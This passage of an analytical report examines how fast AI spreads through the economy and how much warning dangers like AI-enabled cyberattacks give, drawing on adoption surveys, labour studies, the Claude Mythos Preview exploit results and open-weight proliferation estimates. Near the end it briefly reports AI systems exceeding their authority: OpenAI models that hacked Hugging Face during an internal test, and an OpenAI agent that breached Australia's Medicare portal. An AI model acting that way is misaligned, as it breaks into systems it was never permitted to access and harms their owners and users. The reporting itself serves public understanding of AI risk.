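Those two delays can move in opposite directions. In later work, Comin and Martí Mestieri found that over two centuries, poor countries had come closer to rich ones in when they first adopt a technology but had fallen further behind in how intensively they use it. For AI, a near-zero arrival lag is therefore weak evidence that work will be reorganised quickly.

### What the authors have revised

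Narayanan and Kapoor have kept the four steps but revised some related claims. They had said that AI adoption "feels like a tsunami" because of a cognitive bias, but they withdrew that explanation in their 2025 guide. Earlier technologies reached people gradually, so people rarely had to decide whether to use them. AI companies release new abilities to everyone at once, so people constantly have to make that decision.

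Later in 2025, they agreed that their thesis would fail if someone developed and deployed "strong AGI" within a decade. They said so in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written with three forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far exceeds human ability. The two groups defined strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply.

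By July 2026 Narayanan had qualified the thesis, calling the framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". His example was recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that does the research behind better AI. He was not very worried about this, because he thought obstacles outside the laboratory, such as clinical trials, would remain.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a research organisation whose work will include measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement. They also write that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change". The 2025 essay held that keeping control of AI would not need drastic policy interventions. The two statements are compatible, because the institutional change concerns reforming courts, regulators and professions rather than controlling AI. But it is no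 longer accurate to cite Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan for the view that institutions will adjust on their own.

Evidence is already available on two of their predictions. The 2025 essay predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. That prediction still holds, but barely. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters led the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025.

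The other prediction, which both groups made in Asterisk, has done worse. They expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. In October 2026 OpenAI published a model's solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. The model mostly worked from a single prompt per problem, as Mowshowitz noted in *New Math from OpenAI*. If mathematics counts as science, both groups were proved wrong more than two years before that date. Narayanan has argued that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer, and proofs are the best example, so the error is stronger evidence against his timing than against his view of the economy.

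### Three things called adoption

People who disagree about how fast AI is spreading are often measuring different things. "Adoption" can mean that someone has tried AI, that they use it regularly, or that they have reorganised their work around it. Someone can try AI in an afternoon, but they will use it regularly only if they have a recurring task for which it is worth the trouble. To reorganise their work around it, they usually need the consent of colleagues, managers and customers.

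User counts measure something close to the first. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. Someone who asks one question a week counts as much in OpenAI's total as a programmer who uses its models all day.

Narayanan and Kapoor are particularly scathing about a popular chart on which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in about two months, far faster than Facebook or Netflix. They are right that the comparison is misleading, because social networks are of little use until friends join, and Netflix started with a small catalogue and a subscription fee. By their account, ChatGPT then took about a year to go from 100 million to 200 million users. The total has since grown sixfold from 200 million, so it would have been a mistake to expect the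 slow growth of that second year to continue.

Population surveys are better because the researchers choose the respondents. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run the best-known American one, with about 5,000 working-age adults in each round. In August 2024, two years after the first mass-market product, about 40 percent had used generative AI. Personal computers had reached 20 percent after three years. By August 2025 the share using generative AI was about 55 percent, and 37 percent of employed people used it for work. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* similarly reports that generative AI reached 53 percent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet.

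The same survey gives much lower figures for the share of work time that involves AI. In August 2024 AI assisted between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of all work hours. A later version of the question gave 4.1 percent that November and 5.7 percent in August 2025. Dividing 5.7 by the 37 percent who used AI for work suggests that they used it for about 15 percent of their hours, or six hours in a forty-hour week. Narayanan and Kapoor think it quite possible that generative AI spread more slowly than the PC once intensity of use is taken into account, because computers were expensive in the 1980s and people who bought one probably used it a good deal.

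Surveys of firms disagree by even more. The *AI Index* reports that 88 percent of organisations use AI, citing a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, while the US Census Bureau's business survey gave about 18 percent at the end of 2025. McKinsey asked about 2,000 respondents, many of them at large companies, whether their organisation used AI in any part of the business. The Census Bureau samples over a million American businesses, most of them small, and asks whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Its 18 percent figure counts every firm equally, regardless of size.

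The bureau also changed its question in late 2025. It had asked whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10 percent said yes. It then asked whether a firm used AI in any business function, and the share jumped. Joining the two series therefore shows a sudden acceleration that comes from the change in wording.

Some companies can observe use directly. For the *Anthropic Economic Index*, Anthropic matches samples of conversations with its Claude models to a US government list of the tasks in each occupation. In January 2026 it reported that people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49 percent of occupations, up from 36 percent a year before. These figures show that the range of uses is widening, but not what share of the people in those occupations use Claude, because a task can be counted after only a few enthusiasts have tried it.

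Revenue has grown faster than almost any of these measures. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. Expert forecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. Spending on this scale probably reflects more than trial use, but a few heavy users can account for much of it, especially now that software companies run AI agents around the clock. High revenue also doesn't mean that the industry covers its costs. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a long-running Stanford study of AI as finding that AI "is not yet paying its way".

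Evidence of reorganised work is the thinnest. The *AI Index* found that in nearly every business function, fewer than 10 percent of organisations had deployed AI agents. Narayanan said in July 2026 that the last of his four steps had not really started. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), who is no sceptic about the technology, writes in *When will average people feel AI's impact?* that AI is "still a rounding error in everyday life". He blames this partly on a lack of tangible new goods like the cars that came from earlier industrial revolutions. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel (2026) finds the adoption of generative AI ordinary, "boring even".

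### Effects on jobs so far

If AI had already reorganised much work, employment data should show it. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) links survey answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful, to official records of pay and hours. Users reported saving about 3 percent of their time, but the effect on earnings and recorded hours was close to zero, and average effects larger than 1 percent could be ruled out. The surveys ended in 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks, so the results are very limited evidence about the effects of current models.

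Researchers at Yale University's Budget Lab compared the mix of occupations in the United States before and after ChatGPT's release and found no discernible disruption 33 months later. This method would detect a large shift of workers between occupations, but not a small one or one confined to a particular age group.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, uses payroll records covering millions of American workers to compare employment by age. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations, after the researchers adjusted for shocks that hit a whole firm. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. This is the strongest evidence to date that AI is affecting employment. However, the fall may partly reflect cuts at technology companies,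 which had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose, just as ChatGPT appeared. The pattern was similar outside technology firms, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it.

Studies from 2026 are consistent with this. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers, but suggestive evidence that hiring of young workers had slowed. In *Firm Data on AI*, Ivan Yotzov, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in four countries. About 70 percent of their firms used AI, but more than 80 percent reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected effects over the next three years, including a 0.7 percent cut in employment.

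Narayanan explains the small numbers with software engineering, where AI agents have spread fastest. He divides the job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering something the engineer can answer for. Writing code was perhaps a third of the work, so a tool that made coding instantaneous would let an engineer finish only 1.5 times as much. Cheaper code also increases demand for code. In an interview with Lorica (2026), *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs*, MIT's Neil Thompson uses similar reasoning and expects AI to take over tasks before it takes over jobs.

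The limit of 1.5 holds only as long as AI doesn't help with the other two thirds. An agent that can find out what a customer wants and test the result would raise the limit. So small effects in 2025 support the thesis about the past, but they are weak evidence against the view that the change will begin when AI can do the whole job.

### Unreliability and staged permission

Part of the delay comes from defects in the models. Narayanan's team at Princeton University compared the capability and reliability of models that three leading companies released over about 24 months. They measured reliability by whether an agent gives the same result each time, copes with small changes, knows when it has failed, and fails in ways people can repair. Capability rose sharply, but reliability rose by only 5 or 10 percentage points.

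Average accuracy doesn't show how an agent's failures are distributed, which affects how much work a firm can hand over. An agent with 70 percent accuracy might succeed every time on 70 percent of tasks, in which case a firm could hand over those tasks and keep the rest. Or it might fail unpredictably three times in ten on any task, and the firm would have to check everything.

Newer models do better but show the same kind of gap. In November 2026, Google researchers led by Kelly published *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 percent when the researchers required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and close variants of each question. Misreading images caused 73 percent of the errors.

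Small error rates add up in long jobs. If an agent gets each step right 97 percent of the time, and one wrong step ruins the result, it completes a job of 20 independent steps about 54 percent of the time. The real figure could be higher, because agents often notice and correct their mistakes. The exam is also harder than ordinary work, since the researchers built it from questions that some model had already got wrong. Even so, the way errors add up gives a company a sound reason to keep people in the process, apart from any reluctance to change.

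The need for regulatory approval also slows adoption. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The state already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications. Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) that supervision loosens as the pilot proceeds, with a doctor approving every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviewing decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checking a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

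A better model would not get through these stages any sooner, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. However, Utah defines the stages by number of patients rather than years, and a popular service could reach its 500th patient within weeks. Staged permission therefore need not take long once a regulator agrees to it. The delay is more likely to come from the number of separate permissions needed. This one covers only acne in Utah, and a mistake with a skin cream does less harm than one with a heart drug.

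### Replies to the thesis

One reply is that AI needs no new equipment. Factories had to buy motors, but people can use AI on phones and computers they already own, as Thomas (2026) points out in *Is AI the most rapidly adopted technology ever?* Thomas, who teaches media history, thinks AI is the fastest-growing technology ever, and a historian at the University of Kansas told him it is the fastest in the state's history. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in their guide that giving people access to a product does not mean they use it well. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose them on any given day.

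That answer works well for productivity but poorly for some harms. When OpenAI later made ChatGPT switch to such models automatically, far more people used them without having to learn anything. A company can change how its product behaves for a billion people overnight. If the change makes the product give worse medical advice, users are exposed to it long before any hospital redesigns its procedures.

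A second reply is that AI can help with its own adoption. Patel, for example, compares an AI to a new employee who reads all the company's files in minutes. An AI could also connect old databases, write down what experienced staff know and train the people who will use it. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* forecast, goes much further. It predicts that within 2 to 10 years AI will enter a loop of self-improvement and become so capable that today's arguments about its limits will no longer matter.

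In 2025, OpenAI sent its own engineers to install AI for customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, so AI was not yet doing this work well by itself. Better models should reduce that work, but they would help less where adoption depends on other people's consent or on waiting. Narayanan's example is a new medicine, which often needs trials with thousands of people over 10 to 15 years. An AI could design a better trial, but researchers would still have to wait five years to learn whether patients survive that long. The argument that AI will speed its own adoption is therefore strongest for software and office work and weakest for medicine, and a single estimate of "decades" for the whole economy probably hides wide differences between sectors.

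Other critics object to the word "normal". Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, observes that financial bubbles, monopolies and large job losses would all count as normal, since earlier technologies brought them too. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, argues that "normal" is the wrong word if those who call AI normal expect it to become able to replace people in much of their work over a few decades. Watters (2026), a critic of technology in education, objects instead in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* that the label is itself a rhetorical move.

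The authors have encouraged this criticism by calling their view "almost tautological", though they say that strong AGI in wide use by 2035 would refute it. Narayanan may also have set an earlier test. According to a comment on a copy of the same forum discussion, he once said that he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. That period is nearly over, and people could still dispute whether today's agents meet the description. The thesis lacks a figure that would count against it well before 2035.

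The LessWrong post *ai is not normal technology* grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about the labour market in 2035, but says that this is the wrong question. The objection has some merit for governance. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks, like benefits, come mainly from deployment, but slow adoption by firms delays only the harms that come from firms' use of AI, not the spread of a dangerous capability from one developer to the next.

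### Measurements that would separate the two views

Both sides want better measurements, and the Asterisk article reports joint work on some. The number of users can't distinguish the two views, because both now predict billions. The share of working hours assisted by AI is more informative. It rose from 4.1 percent in November 2024 to 5.7 percent in August 2025. It will reach 50 percent in about 2046 if it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, or in 2030 if it keeps growing by the same percentage each year. The public data are still too sparse to settle anything, since these two data points fit both views equally well.

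Other measurements would show whether AI is removing the barriers or just pushing against them.

| Measurement | If the barriers hold | If AI is removing them |
|---|---|---|
| Share of working hours assisted by AI | Adds a few percentage points a year | Grows by a similar percentage each year, or faster |
| Right answers on every repeated try | Stay well below single-try scores | Catch up with single-try scores |
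| Time from a model's release to reorganised work | About the same for each generation | Shorter for each generation |
| Supervised cases before an AI may act alone | About as many for each new use | Fewer for each new use |
| Agents' papers on open-ended AI research | Expert reviewers keep rejecting them | Expert reviewers accept them |

The last row gives the earliest warning because it concerns AI self-improvement, which Narayanan names as the exception to his thesis. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the first papers their agents produced, and they plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models. The test can miss an acceleration, though, because a company could be moving much faster while its agents' papers are still rejected. METR attributes much of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI that still needs people for the core of the research.

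## Judging how much warning a danger would give

*Warning time is* the interval between the first usable sign of a danger and the harm itself. Dangers from the same model may give anywhere from several years of warning to none. When a harm doesn't depend on firms adopting AI, the time before it occurs depends mainly on how suddenly an ability appears and how soon someone can misuse it.

### Waves and tides

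The broadest evidence on how AI abilities arrive comes from an MIT group's paper, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026). It likens AI automation to a rising tide, in which success rates rise gradually on short and long tasks alike, so people can watch it happen. The paper contrasts this with a crashing wave, in which models quickly go from almost always failing at a kind of task to almost always succeeding, and workers would hardly see the change coming.

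To find out which picture is right, the researchers began with the 18,786 work tasks in a US Department of Labor database of occupations. They used GPT-4 to select the roughly 63 percent on which a language model could save at least a tenth of the time. GPT-5 then turned these tasks into short written assignments with all the necessary information. The researchers collected answers from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, and asked people with experience in each occupation to rate them on a nine-point scale. Nobody told the raters that AI had written the answers. A 7 meant that the answer barely met the requirements but a manager could accept it without edits. An 8 matched the work of an average worker, and a 9 was better.

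The first version of the study, from March 2026, used more than 17,000 ratings of over 3,000 tasks. The July version uses more than 60,000 ratings of over 6,000 tasks, and its main result is the same. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models of each period succeeded roughly 60 percent of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70 percent of the time in the third quarter of 2025. Success means a score of at least 7. Across all the models and tasks, 60 percent of answers scored at least 7, but only 27 percent scored a 9.

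The case for a gradual tide of progress rests on how little the length of a task matters. In the MIT data, making a task ten times as long lowers a 60 percent chance of success to about 53 percent. The slope is four times as steep in METR's time-horizon tests, which consist mostly of software tasks, and the same change would lower the chance to about 34 percent. When the slope is steep, a slightly better model can suddenly handle tasks that were too long for its predecessor. Mertens and colleagues checked whether METR's very short tasks or errors in the reported task lengths could explain the difference, and thought neither likely. They suspect that the tasks themselves differ. For example, many different letters to a customer would be acceptable, whereas a bug is either fixed or not.

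The flat slope also makes the paper's doubling time misleading. The July version reports that the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. This is shorter than METR's doubling times because, on a flat curve, a small gain in success rate corresponds to a large gain in task length. With METR's slope, the same yearly improvement would give a doubling time of about 11 months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to report the success rate itself, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

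Mertens and colleagues estimate that if that pace continues, models will complete most of these tasks with 88 to 97 percent success by 2030. In March they had forecast 80 to 95 percent by 2029, so part of the increase comes from looking a year further ahead. They conclude that governments have several years to prepare for job disruption. They also call the forecast an upper bound, because growth in computing power may slow. That label now looks doubtful, since the newest model they studied dates from August 2025, before most of the acceleration measured at Anthropic and OpenAI.

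The assignments also leave out much of what makes real work difficult. The researchers limited each assignment to about 150 words and each answer to 700. No model had to open files, use other software or ask a client follow-up questions. The forecast therefore applies to self-contained writing and analysis at a minimal standard, which is only part of most jobs.

The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests something closer to a whole job. It gives AI agents real, paid freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent each for its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A rise of almost 39 percentage points in 13 months looks much more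 like a wave.

### How steady progress becomes a sudden result

The results from the MIT tasks and the freelance projects can both be right, because a project combines many tasks and the client judges the whole. Errors compound over such a job, as in the earlier 20-step example, and so do gains in reliability. If a job has ten independent steps and an AI system gets each one right with probability *p*, its chance of completing the job is *p*¹⁰. At 80 percent per step, the system completes about 11 percent of jobs. At 95 percent it completes about 60 percent, and at 99 percent about 90 percent. The rise from 95 to 99 percent would barely show on a chart of single steps, but it reduces failed jobs from about four in ten to one in ten.

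Mertens and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the slopes they found. In their model, success falls faster with task length when longer tasks have more steps that depend on each other. Length matters little in writing a report, because one weak paragraph need not spoil the rest. It matters more in a computer intrusion, where each step usually needs the access gained in the previous one. Gradual improvement in AI can therefore look steady in office writing but sudden in hacking.

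Earlier work suggests that apparent jumps in ability partly reflect all-or-nothing scoring, and that partial credit would have shown the progress sooner. But some harms are all-or-nothing too. An intruder who completes nine of ten steps may still steal nothing, so the damage can appear suddenly even if the ability grew gradually.

An attacker can also make do with a less reliable model than a company can. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time fails at nearly 90 percent of ten-step jobs, and no hospital would let it work alone. But an attacker who can try 20 times, on the same target or different ones, has about a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The true chance is probably lower, because real attempts are not fully independent and repeated failures may alert the defenders. Still, the unreliability that keeps companies from adopting a model gives much less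 protection against misuse.

By the same arithmetic, measuring progress through a task as well as its completion gives an earlier warning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. A pass-or-fail score would have recorded only a failure. The simulation had no active defenders, though, so progress in it indicates ability but does not predict successful attacks.

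### How much adoption a harm needs

Narayanan and Kapoor describe four steps, from invention to the adaptation of organisations. These steps delay a harm only if the harm depends on them. Sorting harms by the adoption they need shows which harms the steps would delay.

| Harm | Adoption needed | Earliest useful sign |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread loss of office jobs | Thousands of firms reorganise their work | AI's share of working hours, hiring of young workers |
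| Bad advice from a popular chatbot | Many users, but no reorganised work | Tests before an update, then complaints |
| Biological attack | One person or group, plus materials and laboratory work | Tests of whether a model helps novices, suspicious orders |
| Cyberattack | One user | Tests of whether a model can carry out attacks |
| Failure inside a developer | None | The developer's own tests and incident records |

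Job losses give the most warning because AI adoption shows up in surveys and payroll data while most of the jobs still exist. Mertens and colleagues add that workers can't easily escape job losses by moving to other office tasks, because AI is improving at nearly all of them. The warning comes early, but the threatened losses span a large part of the economy at once.

A cyberattack needs only one person with access to a capable model and a reason to use it. The number of victims doesn't depend on how many people use the model. When Anthropic expanded its security programme to more organisations, it estimated that for most of them, a major attack on their software could affect over 100 million people.

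A biological attack also needs only a few people, but someone still has to obtain materials and handle them in a laboratory, and suppliers can screen orders for dangerous DNA. These physical steps give defenders more chances to notice an attack, although better instructions would make attackers' lack of skill less of an obstacle.

An AI model can cause harm before any customer uses it, because the developer's own researchers run it first. According to ORF Middle East, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing data and AI models, during an internal test. People outside the company may get no warning of such dangers before the harm occurs.

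### Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest case of a short warning so far is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not release to the public. Until then, models had been much better at finding flaws in software than at writing *exploits*, programs that use a flaw to make software do something it should not. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Given flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

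Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that each model had 250 attempts. The success rate rose from under 1 percent to 72 percent between models. Every attempt began with a known crash, and the testers had removed several of the browser's protections, including the sandbox that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. The result therefore measures one stage of an attack on a weakened target.

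If each exploit took ten equally difficult steps, the model's success per step would have risen from about 62 to 97 percent, a large improvement but far smaller than the ninetyfold increase in finished exploits. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that their greatest concern in internal testing was the model's ability to build partial exploits and combine them into complete attacks.

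Measures of partial progress gave little warning in this case. Anthropic regularly tests its models on a five-level scale that runs from a simple crash to full control of a program. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and went no higher, while Mythos Preview reached the top level on ten separate targets. One month before the announcement, Anthropic had also written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, which was true of that model but did little to predict what Mythos Preview could do.

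Watching for specialised training would not have helped either. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to write exploits, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The model also increased the number of possible attackers. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning.

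Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security tests into one index and puts Mythos Preview roughly 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out the same month, was 2 to 3 months ahead. A defender who had extrapolated the trend would have expected Mythos Preview's level of ability in about November 2026, and would have had about seven months less to prepare than planned.

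The advance in finding flaws is less certain. Earlier models could already do this well. In curl, one of the most heavily checked programs, Mythos Preview found a single minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 major organisations publicly recorded. The number was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. Epoch AI later concluded that better tools almost certainly explain some of the increase, but that people may also have been searching harder.

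Sceptics also pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests and had launched without leading to a catastrophe. Epoch AI replied that some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. The sceptics are right that a dangerous ability doesn't produce a disaster on the day it appears, since an attacker still needs access, a target and a motive.

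Outsiders got much of their warning because Anthropic restricted access to the model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave it to a group of large technology companies and over 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could repair that software before attackers had similar tools. (Anthropic and OpenAI later withheld the details of weaknesses they had found in widely used cryptography for a similar reason.) A company with less patience or less money could have released the model at once, and defenders would have had no head start.

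The project soon showed that finding flaws was easier than fixing them. Within about a month, the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, according to Anthropic's first progress report. In the open-source software that Anthropic scanned separately, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Many of these maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The total was low partly because the reports were recent. But by 2 November, Anthropic's disclosure dashboard, which also counts less serious flaws, showed 629 fixes for 5,087 reports, or about one in eight.

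Publishing a fix for a software flaw doesn't end the danger. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, explain that much real-world damage comes from flaws that are already public but that many users have not yet patched. Attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. A warning that prompts developers to publish thousands of fixes can therefore increase the danger for anyone who installs them late.

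### How long before others have the same ability

Restricting access to one model delays misuse only until another developer builds an equivalent. *Proliferation* is the spread of a capability from its first developer to others and eventually to open-weight models. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall it, monitor its users, or ban them, and anyone with the weights can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

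Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that, as of October 2026, open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 7 months on cyber abilities. This estimate, the newest available, is based on GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on Epoch's index of security tests. In July, AISI had put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It warned that this did not show whether open-weight developers would match the recent jump from Mythos Preview. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks when it came out, but found it significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

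For AI capability in general, Epoch AI estimated an average lag for open models of four months in May 2026, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, possibly because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. If so, the private tests are a better guide to how long a dangerous ability takes to spread.

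Another limitation of these estimates is that they measure how long ago closed models were as good as today's open ones, but a defender needs to know how soon open models will be as good as today's closed ones. If open-weight models improve by 14 points a year, the recent rate for the best public models, they will need about seven months to gain 8 points. At twice that rate, they would need about three and a half months. An acceleration that reaches open-weight developers would therefore shorten the warning even if the gap in capability stayed the same.

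Costs are falling as well. In AISI's tests, a long run of a simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight. DeepSeek V4-Pro was less capable, so the cost per success matters more than the cost per run. On tasks that it and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28, about 45 times less. Lower costs let an attacker who only has to succeed once make more attempts.

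In October, Epoch AI also reported that GLM-5.3 could turn the security fixes in six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. People outside any restricted programme can already carry out this part of an attack. The result doesn't show that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview, because working from published fixes is easier than finding new flaws.

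### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between the arrival of a frontier model and that of widely available equivalents an "adaptation buffer". During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. The buffer begins when people can clearly foresee the ability and ends when it is widely available. Better forecasts lengthen the buffer by starting it earlier, and limited restrictions on access lengthen it by delaying its end.

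Toner's argument depends on the difference between restricting the frontier and restricting a fixed level of ability. The most advanced models need more and more computing power, so governments can keep track of who builds them. But the cost of reaching any given level keeps falling. Toner imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land. Permanent restrictions on an AI ability would likewise become intrusive and ineffective, though a delay of some months may be achievable.

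*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) contains an earlier form of the idea, observing that controlling which systems people build and how they spread gets harder as the number of developers grows. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute similarly argues for resilience because it spreads defences across society, whereas restrictions depend on a single chokepoint. A buffer is useful only if people use it to prepare, and the essay warns that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience and that, if this continues, they may be forced into harsher measures that work less well.

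Toner acknowledges that a buffer may be too short, or that several threats may arrive at once. There may also be no buffer if someone discovers a technique that makes already released models much better at hacking. A forecast based only on new releases would miss this.

Another difficulty is that, as ORF Middle East points out, only a few hundred approved organisations can use the most capable American models for security work, and nobody compiling such a list can predict who will be attacked next. For everyone else, open-weight models may be the only realistic defence, which complicates any attempt to delay them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, thinks a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, answers that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang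 can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

The Mythos case gives a rough idea of how long a buffer can be. If the latest cyber lag of six or seven months applied to Mythos Preview, the buffer after its announcement would have ended in October or November 2026, when maintainers had fixed about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported. The real buffer could be longer, because open-weight developers may need more time to match an unusually large jump. Still, on this evidence it is reasonable to plan for months of warning before a new cyber ability spreads, and unsafe to count on years.

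### What slow diffusion delays

Slow diffusion protects against harms that build up as firms change how they work. The main example is mass unemployment among office workers. This protection is limited because firms in the same industry face similar costs, so many may wait until AI can do whole projects reliably and then adopt it at about the same time. The rise in the *Remote Labor Index* makes this more plausible than the MIT forecast alone would suggest. Even then, the firms would need time to reorganise.

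Slow adoption of AI by firms gives almost no protection against an ability that one person can misuse, and it can make matters worse, because defences have to be adopted too. A hospital that takes years to trust an AI system may also take months to replace old software or install a security update. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how slowly organisations change, that is a reason to expect more damage from cyberattacks.

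Adoption has even less bearing on failures inside a developer, because the danger comes from systems the public can't yet use. A government that relied on adoption statistics would get no warning of such failures, because the useful signs are in the company's own tests and incident records. Toner is also much less confident that adaptation will help against models that escape human control, since people have no experience of machines more capable than themselves.

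## Timing how long institutions take to respond

A government that expects a few months' warning of a new cyber ability needs to know what it can finish in that time, and recent attempts to govern AI give a fair idea. Officials have issued orders and advice within days or weeks. But California and New York each needed almost two years to get from a first bill to rules in force, and the European Union's most detailed rules will take more than seven years from proposal to full effect.

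### Five stages

A response to a danger goes through five stages.

1. *Noticing* runs from the first usable sign of the danger until someone with the power to act knows about it.
2. *Agreeing* lasts until those people settle what to do. For a law, this is the time from the first published proposal to the deal or vote that fixes the text.
3. *Enacting* is the formal step that makes the text binding, such as a governor's signature or publication in an official journal.
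4. *Taking effect* lasts until people have to comply.
5. *Enforcing* lasts until an authority can check whether they comply and starts doing so.

If the stages follow one another, the response time is the sum of their durations. A government can shorten it by overlapping the stages, for example by hiring inspectors while parliament is still voting.

In public debate, people tend to count only the second and third stages. *The closing window for AI governance*, an analysis by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, criticizes the EU's AI Act for taking over three years to pass. It did take that long, but the Act's last rules will not apply until four years after it passed.

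### Learning of an incident late

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". Australian officials could not begin to respond for about three months because they didn't know about the breach.

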